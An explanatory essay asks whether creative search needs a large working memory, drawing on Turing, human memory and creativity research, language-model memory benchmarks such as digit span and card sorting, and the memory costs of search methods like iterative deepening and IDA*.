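# Does creative search need a large working memory, and do memory limits stop AI from becoming superhuman?

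## What is claimed about memory, search and superhuman AI?

In artificial intelligence, search means going through possible solutions to a problem until one works. A chess program searches through moves, a theorem prover searches through steps of a proof, and some psychologists describe invention in the same terms. Working memory is the changeable information a system holds and uses while working on a problem, as distinct from its existing knowledge. Every real machine has limited working memory, including large language models, the AI systems that learn to predict text and that people now use for programming, mathematics and research.

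Some people hold that a system with bounded memory cannot become superhuman. Others reply that finding solutions, even creative ones, takes a lot of time and knowledge but little working memory. "Superhuman" here means better than the best people at a stated task, such as playing Go or proving theorems of a certain kind. This is narrower than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do more or less any intellectual work a person can. Much of the writing on memory is about AGI, but even if memory limits did rule out AGI, they might not rule out a superhuman theorem prover.

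### The low-memory argument

The case for the view that little memory is enough runs as follows.

1. Many hard problems, creative ones among them, come with a verifier: a test, proof checker or scoring program that tells whether, or how well, a candidate solution works.
2. To search for a solution, a system has to hold only a current candidate, a way to vary it, and the verifier's verdict. It can throw the rest away.
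3. Knowledge is what makes the variations good ones, and a trained model keeps its knowledge in its weights, the numbers that training has set. Knowledge therefore takes up no working memory.
4. A system that knows enough, and tries candidates fast enough for long enough, will find solutions that the best people miss.
5. So a system with bounded working memory could outperform people.

The conclusion is modest because it allows that more memory might help a great deal. The argument also leaves out work for which nobody has a good test. Even a single candidate can be large, and a system altering a million-line program has to keep those lines somewhere. But the argument depends mostly on the words "long enough", which could mean a weekend or longer than the age of the universe.

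This form of the argument is a reconstruction with no single originator, though parts of it are as old as the field. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) cited estimates of the brain's storage ranging from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He leaned towards the low end and believed that the higher types of thinking use only a very small fraction of it. He wrote that he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ digits to do well at his imitation game, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by their written answers. He put the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at twice that. Turing was counting all storage, including the program and its knowledge, so his 10⁹ figure is not an estimate of working memory.

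Turing came closer to the modern argument in a remark about random search. Suppose we want a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. We can count up from 51, or draw numbers at random until one works. Turing observed that random drawing makes it unnecessary to keep track of the values already tried. The disadvantage is that we may try the same value twice, which he thought unimportant if there are several solutions. His example has only one, 81. With 149 candidates, a searcher who draws at random and keeps no record needs 149 tries on average, against 75 for one who crosses off each failure, so forgetting roughly doubles the work here but does not prevent success. Turing saw the same method in evolution, where he could not see how anyone would keep a list of the genetic combinations already tried.

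Some two decades later, Herbert Simon argued in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* that any problem solving will look ill structured if the solver is a serial machine with access to a very large long-term or external memory. A simple step-by-step process could therefore produce work that seems to follow no method, and Simon saw no reason to think AI would need unknown concepts or techniques to do this. More recently, Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* describes intelligence as "sufficient compute applied to search over programs" and adds that the best program will be relatively long. This fits the low-memory argument only if the long program is stored in the weights or somewhere else outside the searcher's working memory.

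### Where a language model keeps its information

A language model stores what it learned in training in its weights, which stay fixed while people use it. Its context window is the most text it can take into account at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). *You Exist In The Long Context* compares the weights to long-term memory and the context window to short-term memory. The paper gives the example of a role-playing game based on the book *The Infernal Machine*, and attributes the game's factual accuracy more to the longer context windows of newer models than to larger training sets.

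Text the model writes also enters the window. Reasoning models use this by writing a chain of thought, which is intermediate text they use as scratch paper before answering.

Most language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, and the model uses the keys and values of all earlier tokens to produce the next one. The software stores them in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them, and this cache grows with the text. A recurrent model instead stores everything it retains from the text in a recurrent state, a fixed-size set of numbers that it overwrites as it processes more tokens.

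A model may have an external store of files, databases or notes that it can write to and read again. It reaches this store through the harness, the software that feeds the model input and runs its tools. The harness also handles context management, applying the rules for which text stays in the window, leaves it or comes back.

An example gives an idea of the sizes. The KV cache takes up, in bytes,

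2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens.

The 2 stands for one key and one value, KV heads are parallel sets of keys and values within a layer, and the head dimension is the length of each key or value. Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba released in 2025 with downloadable weights, has 36 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128. At 2 bytes per number, each token takes 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes. A recurrent model with 36 layers, 32 heads per layer and a 128 by 128 grid of numbers in each head would have a state of 36 × 32 × 128 × 128 × 2 bytes, or 37.7 megabytes, however long the text runs.

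| Length of text | KV cache | Recurrent state | The text itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 37.7 MB | 37.7 MB | 0.6 KB |
| 32,768 tokens | 4.8 GB | 37.7 MB | 70 KB |
| 131,072 tokens | 19.3 GB | 37.7 MB | 280 KB |

The last column allows a little over 17 bits per token, enough to pick one token out of a vocabulary of about 150,000. At 131,072 tokens, which Qwen3-8B reaches with an extension technique, the cache takes more room than the weights (about 16 gigabytes). But the text and the weights fully determine the cache, so running the model over the same text again produces the same keys and values. Such a model's working memory is therefore gigabytes if one counts everything the machine must keep at hand, but a few hundred kilobytes if one counts only the part that can differ from one problem to the next. Turing's 10⁹ digits, or 125 megabytes, fall between the two. A recurrent model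 cannot recover what its state has lost unless the harness feeds it the text again.

How much work fits in a context window depends on how the work is recorded. According to Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, a million tokens of screenshots cover at most half an hour of computer use, and ten million cover about six hours. If text and audio are enough to capture the experience, about 40 million tokens might hold several months of it.

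### Time, space and two kinds of machine

Computer scientists judge an algorithm by how the time and space it needs grow with the size of its input. Time is the number of elementary steps it takes. Space is the working storage it needs, not counting the input, which it may reread freely but not change. To find the largest of a million numbers, an algorithm has to remember only the largest so far and its place in the list, and it would be odd to count the million numbers as well. Similarly, when someone checks a proof in a library book, the book is the read-only input and their notepad is the space. A language model has less room for its notes because the question and any documents take up part of the same context window, unless the harness lets it fetch them piece by piece.

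Theorists call it a time-space tradeoff when an algorithm that uses less memory must take more steps or use more data. Turing's forgetful searcher is a small example.

A finite automaton, or finite-state machine, has a fixed number of internal states. It reads one symbol at a time, and its current state and that symbol together determine the next state. A device with *b* bits of memory can be in at most 2ᵇ states, so any device with a fixed memory is a finite automaton, however large that memory is. *Memory and attention in deep learning* (2021) treats the Turing machine as a finite automaton extended with a memory tape. The machine can read and write on the tape, which never runs out. To check that every bracket in a formula closes, a machine has to count how many are open. A Turing machine can keep that count on its tape however high it goes, but a finite automaton can only count up to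 a fixed number, so it fails on formulas with deep enough nesting. A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out every computation that a Turing machine can.

Much of the disagreement about memory comes from different meanings of "can". A claim that a model can or cannot solve a problem may be about what is computable with unlimited time, or about what is computable in a reasonable time. It may be about expressivity, which is what some setting of the weights could compute, or learnability, which is whether training finds such a setting. It may also be about the model alone, or the model with its harness, tools and files. People often cite a proof about one of these in arguments about another.

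### The objections, and who makes them

One objection is that a system with finite memory is not a general computer. *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (2015) requires an intelligent machine to be Turing-complete, and *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that a language model with a finite context is equivalent to a finite-state machine. Another objection is that forgetting slows a search, perhaps so much that a search which would succeed in principle never finishes. People who use AI agents for work more often complain that long tasks require accumulated learning, and Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, calls the lack of it "a huge bottleneck".

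*Why We Won't Achieve AGI Until Memory Is A Core Architectural Component* gives an everyday example. Someone who has to stay home for a cable technician works out that Alice should take the car to work to free the reserved parking space. The reasoning is easy, but it depends on facts about one household that no training set contains, so a model's weights cannot supply them.

Steven Byrnes (2020), in *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, asked whether the transformer architecture suits search. He wrote with very low confidence, and in 2023 he warned readers not to assume he still agreed. He started from the premise that people often think better the longer they search, as when they stare at a picture until they spot the camouflaged animal, or try arrangements of lenses and lasers until one meets the specification. A transformer sends each token through a fixed number of layers (96 in OpenAI's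 GPT-3), which limits how far the search can get in one pass.

Byrnes also expected that a network would need much more computation to imitate an algorithm than to have it built in. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, looks ahead through a tree of moves because engineers programmed it to. A generic recurrent network could in principle learn the same procedure, but parallel hardware would then be imitating a step-by-step computer that was itself imitating a parallel algorithm. He guessed that this would be less efficient by maybe a factor of a million. In the comments, one reader replied that a larger network can learn what the tree search contributes. Another doubted this, and read a later study as showing that MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, fell below a strong amateur program at 9×9 Go when researchers removed its search. Byrnes weakened his claim because ordinary neural-network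 code allows more kinds of operation than he had assumed.

Readers also suggested that a model could use its own output as scratch paper. GPT-3 sometimes answered a question correctly only when the prompt led it to talk the problem through, and each token it wrote gave it another pass through the layers. Byrnes partly agreed, but he worried that the model must reprocess its notes every time. If it spends 30 layers getting back to a new idea, it may have too few left to build on it, and an invention might rest on 500 insights, many of which presuppose others. He concluded that new ideas would have to get into the weights. A reader asked why the remaining 66 layers would not be enough, and whether brains face much the same limit with their working memory.

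The point about the cap on layers is much weaker now that reasoning models use long chains of thought. The point about the weights has held up better. It counts against the third premise of the low-memory argument, because an idea that did not exist at training time has to be kept in working memory or an external store.

Some people who expect powerful AI soon cite the same limits as evidence for their view. One pass through a transformer takes a constant amount of computation, regardless of the question's difficulty, and carries nothing over to the next pass that the model could not rebuild from the text. So no retraining will let GPT-3 divide integers of every length in one step. Yet GPT-3 wrote working code and, with a little help, coherent stories. They argue that if a system too constrained for long division can do this, perhaps much of what we call intelligence takes less computation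 than division, and loosening the constraints should make AI much more capable. The argument is suggestive, but GPT-3 was not better than the best people at writing code or stories, and its success on familiar tasks is little evidence of where the limits would begin to impede work on unsolved problems.

*Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* recasts the dispute as one about efficiency. It describes an imaginary world in which investors pay enormous sums for programs that sort lists by insertion sort, which puts each item in turn into its place. Sceptics keep predicting that the programs will fail beyond some list length, and they keep being wrong, because insertion sort works on any list. They should have said that its steps grow with the square of the list's length, while better methods need about *N* log *N* steps for *N* items. For a billion items, that is about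 10¹⁸ steps against 3 × 10¹⁰.

Similarly, a language model can memorise facts and heuristics, which takes capacity that grows with the variety of tasks, or it can run an adaptive algorithm, which needs only constant capacity but uses some combination of context, computing time and external memory while it works. A sceptic could be right that a given task needs more resources than anyone can supply, but would be wrong to call it impossible with unlimited resources. The low-memory argument relies on knowledge in the weights to keep working memory small. This trade-off is a difficulty for that argument, because a system that can rely less on what it memorised may need more context and external memory. Several readers replied that AI doesn't need full generality to be superhuman, because it only has to outperform humans. One of them thought that people come up with a genuinely new concept maybe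 a few times in a lifetime, after many wrong guesses, and that it is nearly always a recombination of old ones.

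## Does working memory predict creativity in people and ability in language models?

People are an obvious test case for the low-memory argument, because they can keep very few things in mind at once and still prove theorems and compose symphonies. Psychologists have measured how much people can hold in mind and tested whether those who can hold more are more creative. More recently, researchers have given similar memory tests to language models.

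### How much can people hold in mind?

A person's memory span is the longest list of digits, letters or words that they can reliably repeat in order after hearing it. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), the psychologist George Miller put the span at about seven items for adults and noted that it depends little on how much information each item carries. People can repeat about nine binary digits, worth one bit each, and about five words from a list of a thousand, worth about ten bits each. Miller concluded that the limit applies to chunks, which are groups of items that a person recognises as a unit. One of his colleagues learned to rename groups of binary digits as single numbers, so that 101 became 5, and could then repeat about 40 binary digits.

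Nelson Cowan argued in *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001) that seven is too high, because people in span tests silently rehearse the list and group its items. He looked at experiments that make this difficult. In some, the list stops without warning, or listeners repeat an irrelevant word throughout. In others, people see a few coloured squares for a fraction of a second and then judge whether one has changed colour. Adults in these experiments held about four chunks, and most held between three and five.

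Four chunks can hold a lot of information if the chunks are large. William Chase and Herbert Simon showed this in 1973 with a chess master, a good club player and a beginner. Each looked at a position from a real game for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. Of roughly 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared. Later studies found that masters keep a small advantage, probably because some familiar patterns arise by chance. Chase and Simon also found that pieces placed in quick succession usually attacked or defended one another or stood close together, and that a pause of more than about two seconds tended to mark the start of a new chunk.

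Simon and Kevin Gilmartin later estimated that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 such patterns. If the number is 50,000, it takes a little under 16 bits to pick one out, and about 62 bits to pick out four chunks. That is slightly less than it takes to specify four of a language model's tokens. The master took years to learn the patterns, and they stay in long-term memory, much as a model's knowledge stays in its weights.

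Large chunks don't explain everything experts can do. Chess masters still remember most of a position after spending half a minute on another task, which should have pushed it out of short-term memory. People interrupted while reading a story can follow it again after only a short delay. In *Long-Term Working Memory* (1995), K. Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed that experts store new information in long-term memory within seconds and keep in short-term memory only the cues for retrieving it. The skill takes long practice and works only in the field where the person acquired it. In one of Ericsson's earlier experiments, a student raised his digit span from seven to about 80 over some 230 hours of practice, mostly by encoding the digits as running times, but his span for letters was still about six.

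This complicates any comparison with machines, because working memory in the broad sense that applies to them would include whatever an expert has stored in long-term memory since starting on a problem. By that definition, a mathematician three weeks into a proof would have far more than four chunks of working memory, even without counting written notes. A language model's weights are fixed, so it has to rely on its context window and external store instead. Human achievement shows that a tiny short-term store is enough for creative work when combined with a fast, writable long-term memory, but not that it is enough alone.

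### Are people with more working memory more creative?

Most research on whether working memory predicts creativity uses two kinds of short tests. Divergent thinking tests ask for many answers, such as unusual uses for a brick, and judges score how many ideas a person has and how original they are. Convergent thinking tests ask for one right answer. In the Remote Associates Test, for example, a person sees "cream, skate, water" and must find a word that goes with all three (ice).

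Two meta-analyses found a weak positive correlation between working memory and creativity. *Memory and creativity*, by Gerver, Griffin and colleagues, combined 525 correlations from 79 studies with 12,846 participants. Working memory had a correlation of .17 with creativity overall, .23 with convergent thinking and .15 with divergent thinking. *A Positive Association between Working Memory Capacity and Human Creativity*, by Gong, Miao and colleagues (2023), included fewer studies, although its literature search was run two years later, in June 2022. Its 28 papers covered 3,104 people and gave a correlation of .083 (95 per cent confidence interval .050 to .115). Oddly, this overall figure is lower than the separate figures for verbal (.119), visual-spatial (.155) and dual tasks (.153), which suggests that the result depends on how the data are pooled.

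Squaring these correlations makes their size easier to judge, because the square is the share of the differences in one measure that goes along with differences in the other. *Working Memory and Intelligence* (Ackerman, Beier and Boyle, 2005) pooled 86 samples, and *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking* (Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues, 2021) pooled 112 studies. Both corrected for measurement error, and this correction raises a correlation, so their rows in the table are not strictly comparable with the others.

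| Relationship | Source | Correlation | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory and general intelligence | Ackerman and colleagues | .48 | 23% |
| Intelligence and divergent thinking | Gerwig and colleagues | .25 | 6% |
| Semantic memory and creativity | Gerver and colleagues | .25 | 6% |
| Working memory and convergent thinking | Gerver and colleagues | .23 | 5% |
| Working memory and divergent thinking | Gerver and colleagues | .15 | 2% |
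| Working memory and creativity | Gong and colleagues | .08 | 0.7% |

Semantic memory, a person's store of facts and concepts, predicts creativity better than working memory does. We would expect this if the low-memory argument is right and creativity depends mostly on knowledge. But the studies mostly measured semantic memory by asking people to name as many animals as they could, or words beginning with F. These tasks resemble the creativity test of naming uses for a brick, and the similarity may account for part of the correlation.

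Results vary a lot around these averages. A review of 57 studies, cited in *Investigating age-related differences in semantic control mechanisms involved in creative cognition*, found that the results depend on the task and the scoring method. *Creativity and working memory capacity in sports* found that working memory capacity did not limit skilled players' creative decisions. The players took a memory test in which they had to remember letters while solving maths problems. According to *Working Memory and Divergent Thinking*, their scores were unrelated to how many solutions they found to attacking situations in football.

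Rodriguez-Boerwinkle, Welhaf and colleagues (2025) found in *Variation in Divergent Thinking, Executive-Control Abilities, and Mind-Wandering* that working memory and attention control both weakly predicted divergent thinking, mainly because they help people filter out uncreative ideas. Both abilities helped much less with producing very original ideas. If this is right, working memory in people contributes more to judging ideas than to generating them. In a machine with an external verifier, the verifier already does part of that judging.

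### Experiments on insight

De Dreu, Nijstad and colleagues (2012), in *Working memory benefits creative insight, musical improvisation, and original ideation*, came closer than correlational studies to testing whether working memory affects creativity. They gave some participants a second mental task to occupy their working memory, and these participants did worse on a creative insight problem. The paper's other three studies compared people with high and low working memory capacity. Spending longer on a task went with more creative results only for people with high capacity, even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence. Over successive improvisations, semi-professional cellists with high capacity became more creative relative to those with low capacity. In a brainstorming task, higher capacity went with more original ideas because it helped people persist with a line of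 thought, rather than switch between lines.

The University of Amsterdam announced these findings under the causal title *Larger working memory stimulates creative thinking* (2012), but only the first experiment changed how much working memory people had available. De Dreu's explanation is that people with more capacity let their minds wander less. A computer program can run the same loop all night without its attention wandering, so this benefit of working memory might not carry over to machines at all.

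Insight problems are puzzles that people often solve suddenly, after dropping a mistaken assumption. In a typical problem, people move one matchstick to correct an equation in Roman numerals. Chuderski and Jastrzębski (2018), in *Much Ado About Aha!*, gave 318 adults 13 working-memory tasks, four reasoning tests and 40 insight problems. Working memory accounted for about 52 per cent of the variance in insight (a correlation of about .72). The link was equally strong for problems that people said they had solved suddenly.

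That is roughly ten times the shared variance that Gerver and colleagues found for convergent thinking. One reason is that combining 13 tasks removes most of the measurement error that weakens a correlation between two single tests. Another is that matchstick sums and mathematical puzzles have much in common with reasoning tests. Gerver and colleagues themselves ask whether convergent tasks measure creativity or intelligence. The strong result therefore concerns short, closed puzzles and is weak evidence about years of open-ended work.

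Some researchers have found instead that high working memory capacity can get in the way. Sian Beilock and Marci DeCaro (2007) used water-jug problems, in which people measure out a given amount of water with three jugs of different sizes. A long formula worked on every problem, and a much shorter one worked on some. Without pressure, people with less working memory were more likely to notice the shorter formula, while people with more kept using the long one. Andrew Jarosz, Gregory Colflesh and Jennifer Wiley (2012) gave men enough vodka to impair their working memory and then set them remote-associates problems. The drinkers solved 58 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for a sober group, and were quicker. Alcohol also affects the brain in other ways, so the difference may not be due to working memory.

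DeCaro, Charles Van Stockum and Mareike Wieth reported in 2016 that people with higher working memory capacity did worse on matchstick problems. Chuderski and Jastrzębski disputed this in *Working Memory Facilitates Insight Instead of Hindering It* (2017), reporting a positive relationship. DeCaro, Van Stockum and Wieth replied in *The Relationship Between Working Memory and Insight Depends on Moderators* (2017) that insight draws both on processes that need a lot of working memory and on looser associative ones, so whether the relationship is positive or negative can depend on the person, the problem and the situation. This seems plausible, but it is hard to test until it predicts when each result will appear. The evidence so far better supports a positive relationship for puzzles in general, with harm mainly where a familiar method blocks a simpler one.

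What people have just read can block them in a similar way. Gerver and colleagues describe an experiment that used problems such as finding the word that goes with "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake" (cheese). People solved fewer of these problems if they had first studied pairs such as cottage–hut, Swiss–chocolate and cake–icing, because they kept remembering those pairs. A perfect record of earlier attempts could also hinder a searcher if it drew the searcher back to ideas that had already failed.

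### What the human studies say about necessity

Nearly everyone in these studies can hold between three and five chunks in working memory. If invention requires some minimum of working memory and all the participants have it, the correlation between memory and creativity could be zero even though nobody could invent anything without memory. A correlation of .72 would not prove that a machine needs a large memory either, because people who score well on memory tests may also control their attention better, and a machine might make up for a small memory by trying far more candidates. Nobody can hold 10,000 chunks, so the studies also can't show what a mind with that capacity would do.

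Experiments can test the question more directly by making people hold other material in mind, which reduces the working memory they have available. But holding that material also takes attention, and it still leaves people with some working memory. The results are mixed. In at least one set of experiments, people under this load solved fewer word puzzles by analysis but about as many by insight.

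The time limits are a bigger problem. The low-memory argument depends on the searcher having enough time, and most of these tests last only minutes. Time does seem to matter, because in brainstorming tests people's ideas come more slowly but become more original as they go on, an effect researchers have known about since the 1960s. A person with low capacity who fails a puzzle in five minutes might have solved it in an afternoon. So the human studies show that working memory is useful when time is short, but they don't show how much of it people need when they have longer.

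### Language models on human memory tests

Two papers reach different conclusions about working memory in language models, largely because they count different things as memory. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) counts the text in the context window as part of a model's memory and reports that models mostly have more working memory than people. *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses tests designed to exclude that text and concludes that models have hardly any.

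de Langis and colleagues tested six models from 2024 with downloadable weights: a smaller and a larger version each of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2. They varied the wording of every prompt in 30 ways. The table gives the range of accuracy across the six models, next to rough estimates for people.

| Task | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat 50 digits in order | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00 |
| Repeat 15 digits in reverse | 0.00–0.83 | 0.00 |
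| Remember numbers while checking sums | 0.92–0.99 | 0.53 |
| Remember words while judging sentences | 0.66–0.98 | 0.48 |
| Say whether an item matches the one two back | 0.68–0.89 | 0.91 |
| Say whether an item matches the one three back | 0.67–0.85 | 0.75 |

Holding information is easy for a transformer, because it only has to copy what is in its context window. People can typically repeat seven digits forwards and five backwards. The models easily repeated 50 forwards, but Qwen2-7B never correctly reversed 15, even though they were all still in its window. The models also did worse than people on the two-back task, where the item to compare changes at every step. So the models are weak at manipulating and updating information.

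*Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* found the same split in 15 frontier models, whose recall of digits was nearly perfect in the original order but fell sharply in reverse. The models that did better in reverse also tended to do better on Raven's Progressive Matrices and ARC-AGI-1, which both test working out the rule behind a visual pattern. With 15 models, this might only mean that stronger models are better at most things. But nearly all of them could store the digits, which counts against the idea that storage limits them.

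Huang and colleagues tested whether language models can hold information that appears nowhere in the text. They used 17 models, including OpenAI versions from May 2024 to April 2025. In the first test, the prompt contained an exchange in which the model had supposedly already thought of a number between 1 and 10. They then asked whether the number was 1, repeating the question 200 times, each in a fresh conversation, and did the same for every other number up to 10. If a model has picked a number and answers truthfully, the ten frequencies of "yes" should add up to about one. Seven of the models answered "no" every time, so their sum was zero. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o reached 1.085 with the range of 1 to 10, but its sum was 2.18 with a range of 1 to 3 and zero with a range of 1 to 30.

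A sum near zero is good evidence that the model had not settled on a number, but a sum near one is weak evidence that it had, since unrelated answers can also add up to one by luck. A transformer could make a hidden choice by encoding a number in the KV cache as it processed the earlier exchange. The same text would produce the same cache, so the model would choose the same number in every conversation, and the frequencies would still add up to one. The tested models had evidently not learned to do this, so their failure reflects what they learned and doesn't establish a limit on what the architecture can express.

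In the second test, two OpenAI models had to imagine an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 173 of 200 trials, and GPT-4o mini in all 200. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the models had no hidden object to consult. But GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 158 trials when they named the object in every question. When they also supplied rankings of the objects by size, weight and so on, it contradicted itself in 145. So most of the failures must have some other cause.

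The third test was a number trick in which a model had to think of four numbers, repeat them, and then move and delete items until two were left. The last two numbers are always identical if the model follows the steps correctly. Models that answered straight away succeeded in at most 26 per cent of trials. Reasoning models, which could write out the intermediate steps, did better. DeepSeek-R1 was right in all 150 trials, o3-mini in 97 per cent and o4-mini in only 36 per cent.

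Huang and colleagues object that a model writing out its steps is like a pupil using a calculator, because the right answer doesn't show that the pupil can do arithmetic. This is a fair objection if we want to know what happens inside a model. But for whether AI can outperform people, it matters much less whether the model keeps its intermediate results in hidden activations or in a chain of thought, since mathematicians write theirs down too.

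### When memory is plentiful and control is poor

de Langis and colleagues also tested two abilities that go along with working memory in people. In the flanker task, the model has to respond to the middle letter of a string and ignore its neighbours. When the neighbours called for the other response, the models were right 40 to 60 per cent of the time, which is about what guessing would give, against 93 to 96 per cent for people. Here a chain of thought helped a lot. It raised Llama-3.1-8B from 47 to 91 per cent and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 64 to 98 per cent, though it took hundreds of tokens or more to do something that people do in under half a second.

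The Wisconsin Card Sorting Task is more revealing, because it is a small search with a verifier. The player can sort each card by count, colour or shape, and must work out which rule applies from the feedback after every card, which is either "correct" or "incorrect". The rule changes without warning every 10 to 15 cards. Healthy adults sort about 77 per cent correctly. Given the same instructions as people, the six models scored between 12 and 32 per cent, no better than picking one of the three rules at random each time.

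A player needs hardly any memory to do well at this task. They can keep the current rule after "correct" and switch to one of the other two after "incorrect". This leads to about two errors per change of rule on average, so the player gets more than 80 per cent right while remembering only the last rule and the last verdict. When the prompt described almost exactly this strategy, the best of the six models reached 50 per cent. Adding headings to the prompt raised the best score to 52 per cent. Lack of storage cannot explain the failure of models that can repeat 50 digits without a mistake.

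How the models fail is less certain. An earlier version of the study, *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), tested the same six models on the same task and found that they often kept using the old rule after it changed, making this error on 31 to 50 per cent of the cards. In the 2026 version, these errors fell below 10 per cent, and most mistakes fitted neither the old rule nor the new one. The models scored low in both versions, but any explanation of their errors would have to account for this difference.

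Reasoning did not reliably help on this task either. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output did no better than ordinary Llama. Qwen3-8B, from 2025, reached 53 per cent with the strategy in its prompt, but 22 per cent when the prompt also had headings. Many chains of thought hit the 30,000-token limit before finishing. In one chain, Qwen3-8B wrote that the previous answer had been correct and then that the rule might have changed, although the instructions were to keep the same rule after a correct answer.

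## How little memory can a search run on?

The memory a search method needs is the most it has to store at any one time. Many methods need very little, even when there are trillions of possible solutions. This measure leaves out the input, as usual, and the knowledge built into the program.

### Trying candidates one at a time

In generate-and-test, a program produces a candidate, runs the verifier on it, and moves on to the next if the candidate fails. For a combination lock with 12 dials and 10 digits on each, a program can start at 000000000000 and count upwards. It stores one 12-digit number, which takes 40 bits. That number is a complete record of the failures, because the program has already tried everything below it. Like Turing's random searcher, a program that tries candidates in a fixed order doesn't need a list of past failures, but it also avoids the random searcher's risk of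 repeating them.

A program that makes no random choices needs at least about 40 bits of memory to take 10¹² steps and then stop. If it ever returned to an earlier internal state, it would loop forever. It must therefore pass through 10¹² different states, and it takes 40 bits to tell that many apart.

Local search can be much faster if the verifier gives a score. The program keeps one candidate, changes a small part of it, and keeps the change unless the score drops. For a school timetable with 1,000 lessons and 40 time slots, it needs about 1.5 kilobytes to hold the old version and the new one. The search can get stuck on a timetable that no small change improves. The usual remedies are to accept an occasional change for the worse or to restart from a different timetable, and both need hardly any extra memory. *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues, 2025) uses a language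 model in much the same way. In each round of what the paper calls sequential refinement, the model is given the problem and its previous answer, and tries to write a better one.

### Searching a tree of choices

Many problems need a sequence of choices, such as the moves in a puzzle or the steps in a proof. We can draw the possibilities as a tree, with the starting position at the top and a branch for each choice. *Depth-First Iterative-Deepening* (Korf, 1985) compared three ways of searching such a tree. A tree with 10 choices at each of 12 steps has 10¹² positions on the bottom level and about 1.11 × 10¹² altogether.

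Breadth-first search goes through all the positions one step from the start, then all those two steps away, and so on, so the first solution it finds is one of the shortest. But it has to keep one whole level in memory to produce the next, and by the end it holds about 10¹² positions. Korf's count is 10¹¹, because a program can test each position on the last level as it appears and then discard it. At 100 bytes per position, that is still 10 terabytes. In Korf's example, a 1985 computer would fill its memory in one minute.

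Depth-first search follows one sequence of choices to the bottom, backs up to the last position with an untried choice, and takes that one. It only has to store the path it is on, which has 12 positions. Many versions produce all 10 successors of a position at once and keep the nine they are not yet following. *Notes on Iterative Deepening* counts these too, which gives 12 + 12 × 9 = 120 positions, or 12 kilobytes. Someone has to decide beforehand how deep the search should go. The search misses the solution if the limit is too low, and it can waste a lot of time below the solution's level if the limit is too high.

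Iterative deepening runs a depth-first search with a limit of one step, throws everything away, starts again with a limit of two steps, and continues until it finds a solution. It finds a shortest solution, as breadth-first search does, with the memory of depth-first search. It looks wasteful because it generates the top level 12 times. But 90 per cent of the positions are on the bottom level, and it generates those only once. The total is

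12 × 10 + 11 × 10² + … + 2 × 10¹¹ + 1 × 10¹² ≈ 1.23 × 10¹²,

which is 11 per cent more than breadth-first search generates. With only two choices at each step, it would be about twice as many.

| Method | Positions stored | Positions generated | Time at a million a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first | 10¹¹ to 10¹² | 1.11 × 10¹² | 13 days |
| Depth-first, limit of 12 | 12 to 120 | up to 1.11 × 10¹² | up to 13 days |
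| Iterative deepening | 12 to 120 | 1.23 × 10¹² | 14 days |

Korf proved that, on trees, no search that uses only the rules and the test for a solution can beat iterative deepening by more than a constant factor in time or memory. The proof doesn't apply to problems in which many sequences of moves lead to the same position, because a program that keeps no record of visited positions may explore that position again each time it gets there.

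Korf also tested a version that uses some knowledge. In the Fifteen Puzzle, a player slides 15 numbered tiles around a four-by-four frame until they are in order. The sum of the tiles' distances from their places is the minimum number of moves a solution could take. Korf's program, IDA*, stops following a path when the moves so far plus this estimate exceed a limit. If it finds no solution within the limit, it starts again with a higher one. It solved all 100 random puzzles, with a median time of 30 minutes. At over 1.5 million positions a minute, that is about 45 million positions per puzzle, yet the longest solution had 66 moves and would fit in about half a kilobyte. A*, the standard method, uses the same estimate but stores the positions it generates. It ran out of memory after about 30,000 positions and solved none of the puzzles.

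A little memory can still save a lot of time. Chess programs that use iterative deepening remember the best move from each round and try it first in the next. Korf reports that this cut the next round short in about 70 per cent of cases. The saving is far larger when a program can search backwards from the goal as well as forwards from the start. In the 12-step example, it could store the million positions six steps from the start and look for a match among those six steps back from the goal. The stored positions would take up 100 megabytes at 100 bytes each, and the search would finish in seconds instead of two weeks. Korf used a similar method to find solutions of up to 11 moves for Rubik's Cube. This method works only if the program knows the goal position in advance and can run the moves backwards. An inventor usually has a test for success but no finished example to work back from.

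### Problems with short solutions

Generate-and-test works for every problem in NP, a class that includes many puzzles, scheduling problems and design problems. NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the proof's length and the time to check it grow polynomially, or no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. One NP problem is deciding whether a mathematical statement has a formal proof of at most a million characters.

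PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. If the possible proofs are at most *p* bits long, a program can write down *p* zeros, run the checker, erase the checker's working, add one to the string and run the checker again. It continues until the checker accepts or the strings run out. It needs room for only one string and one run of the checker, and a checker that finishes in polynomial time can use only a polynomial amount of memory.

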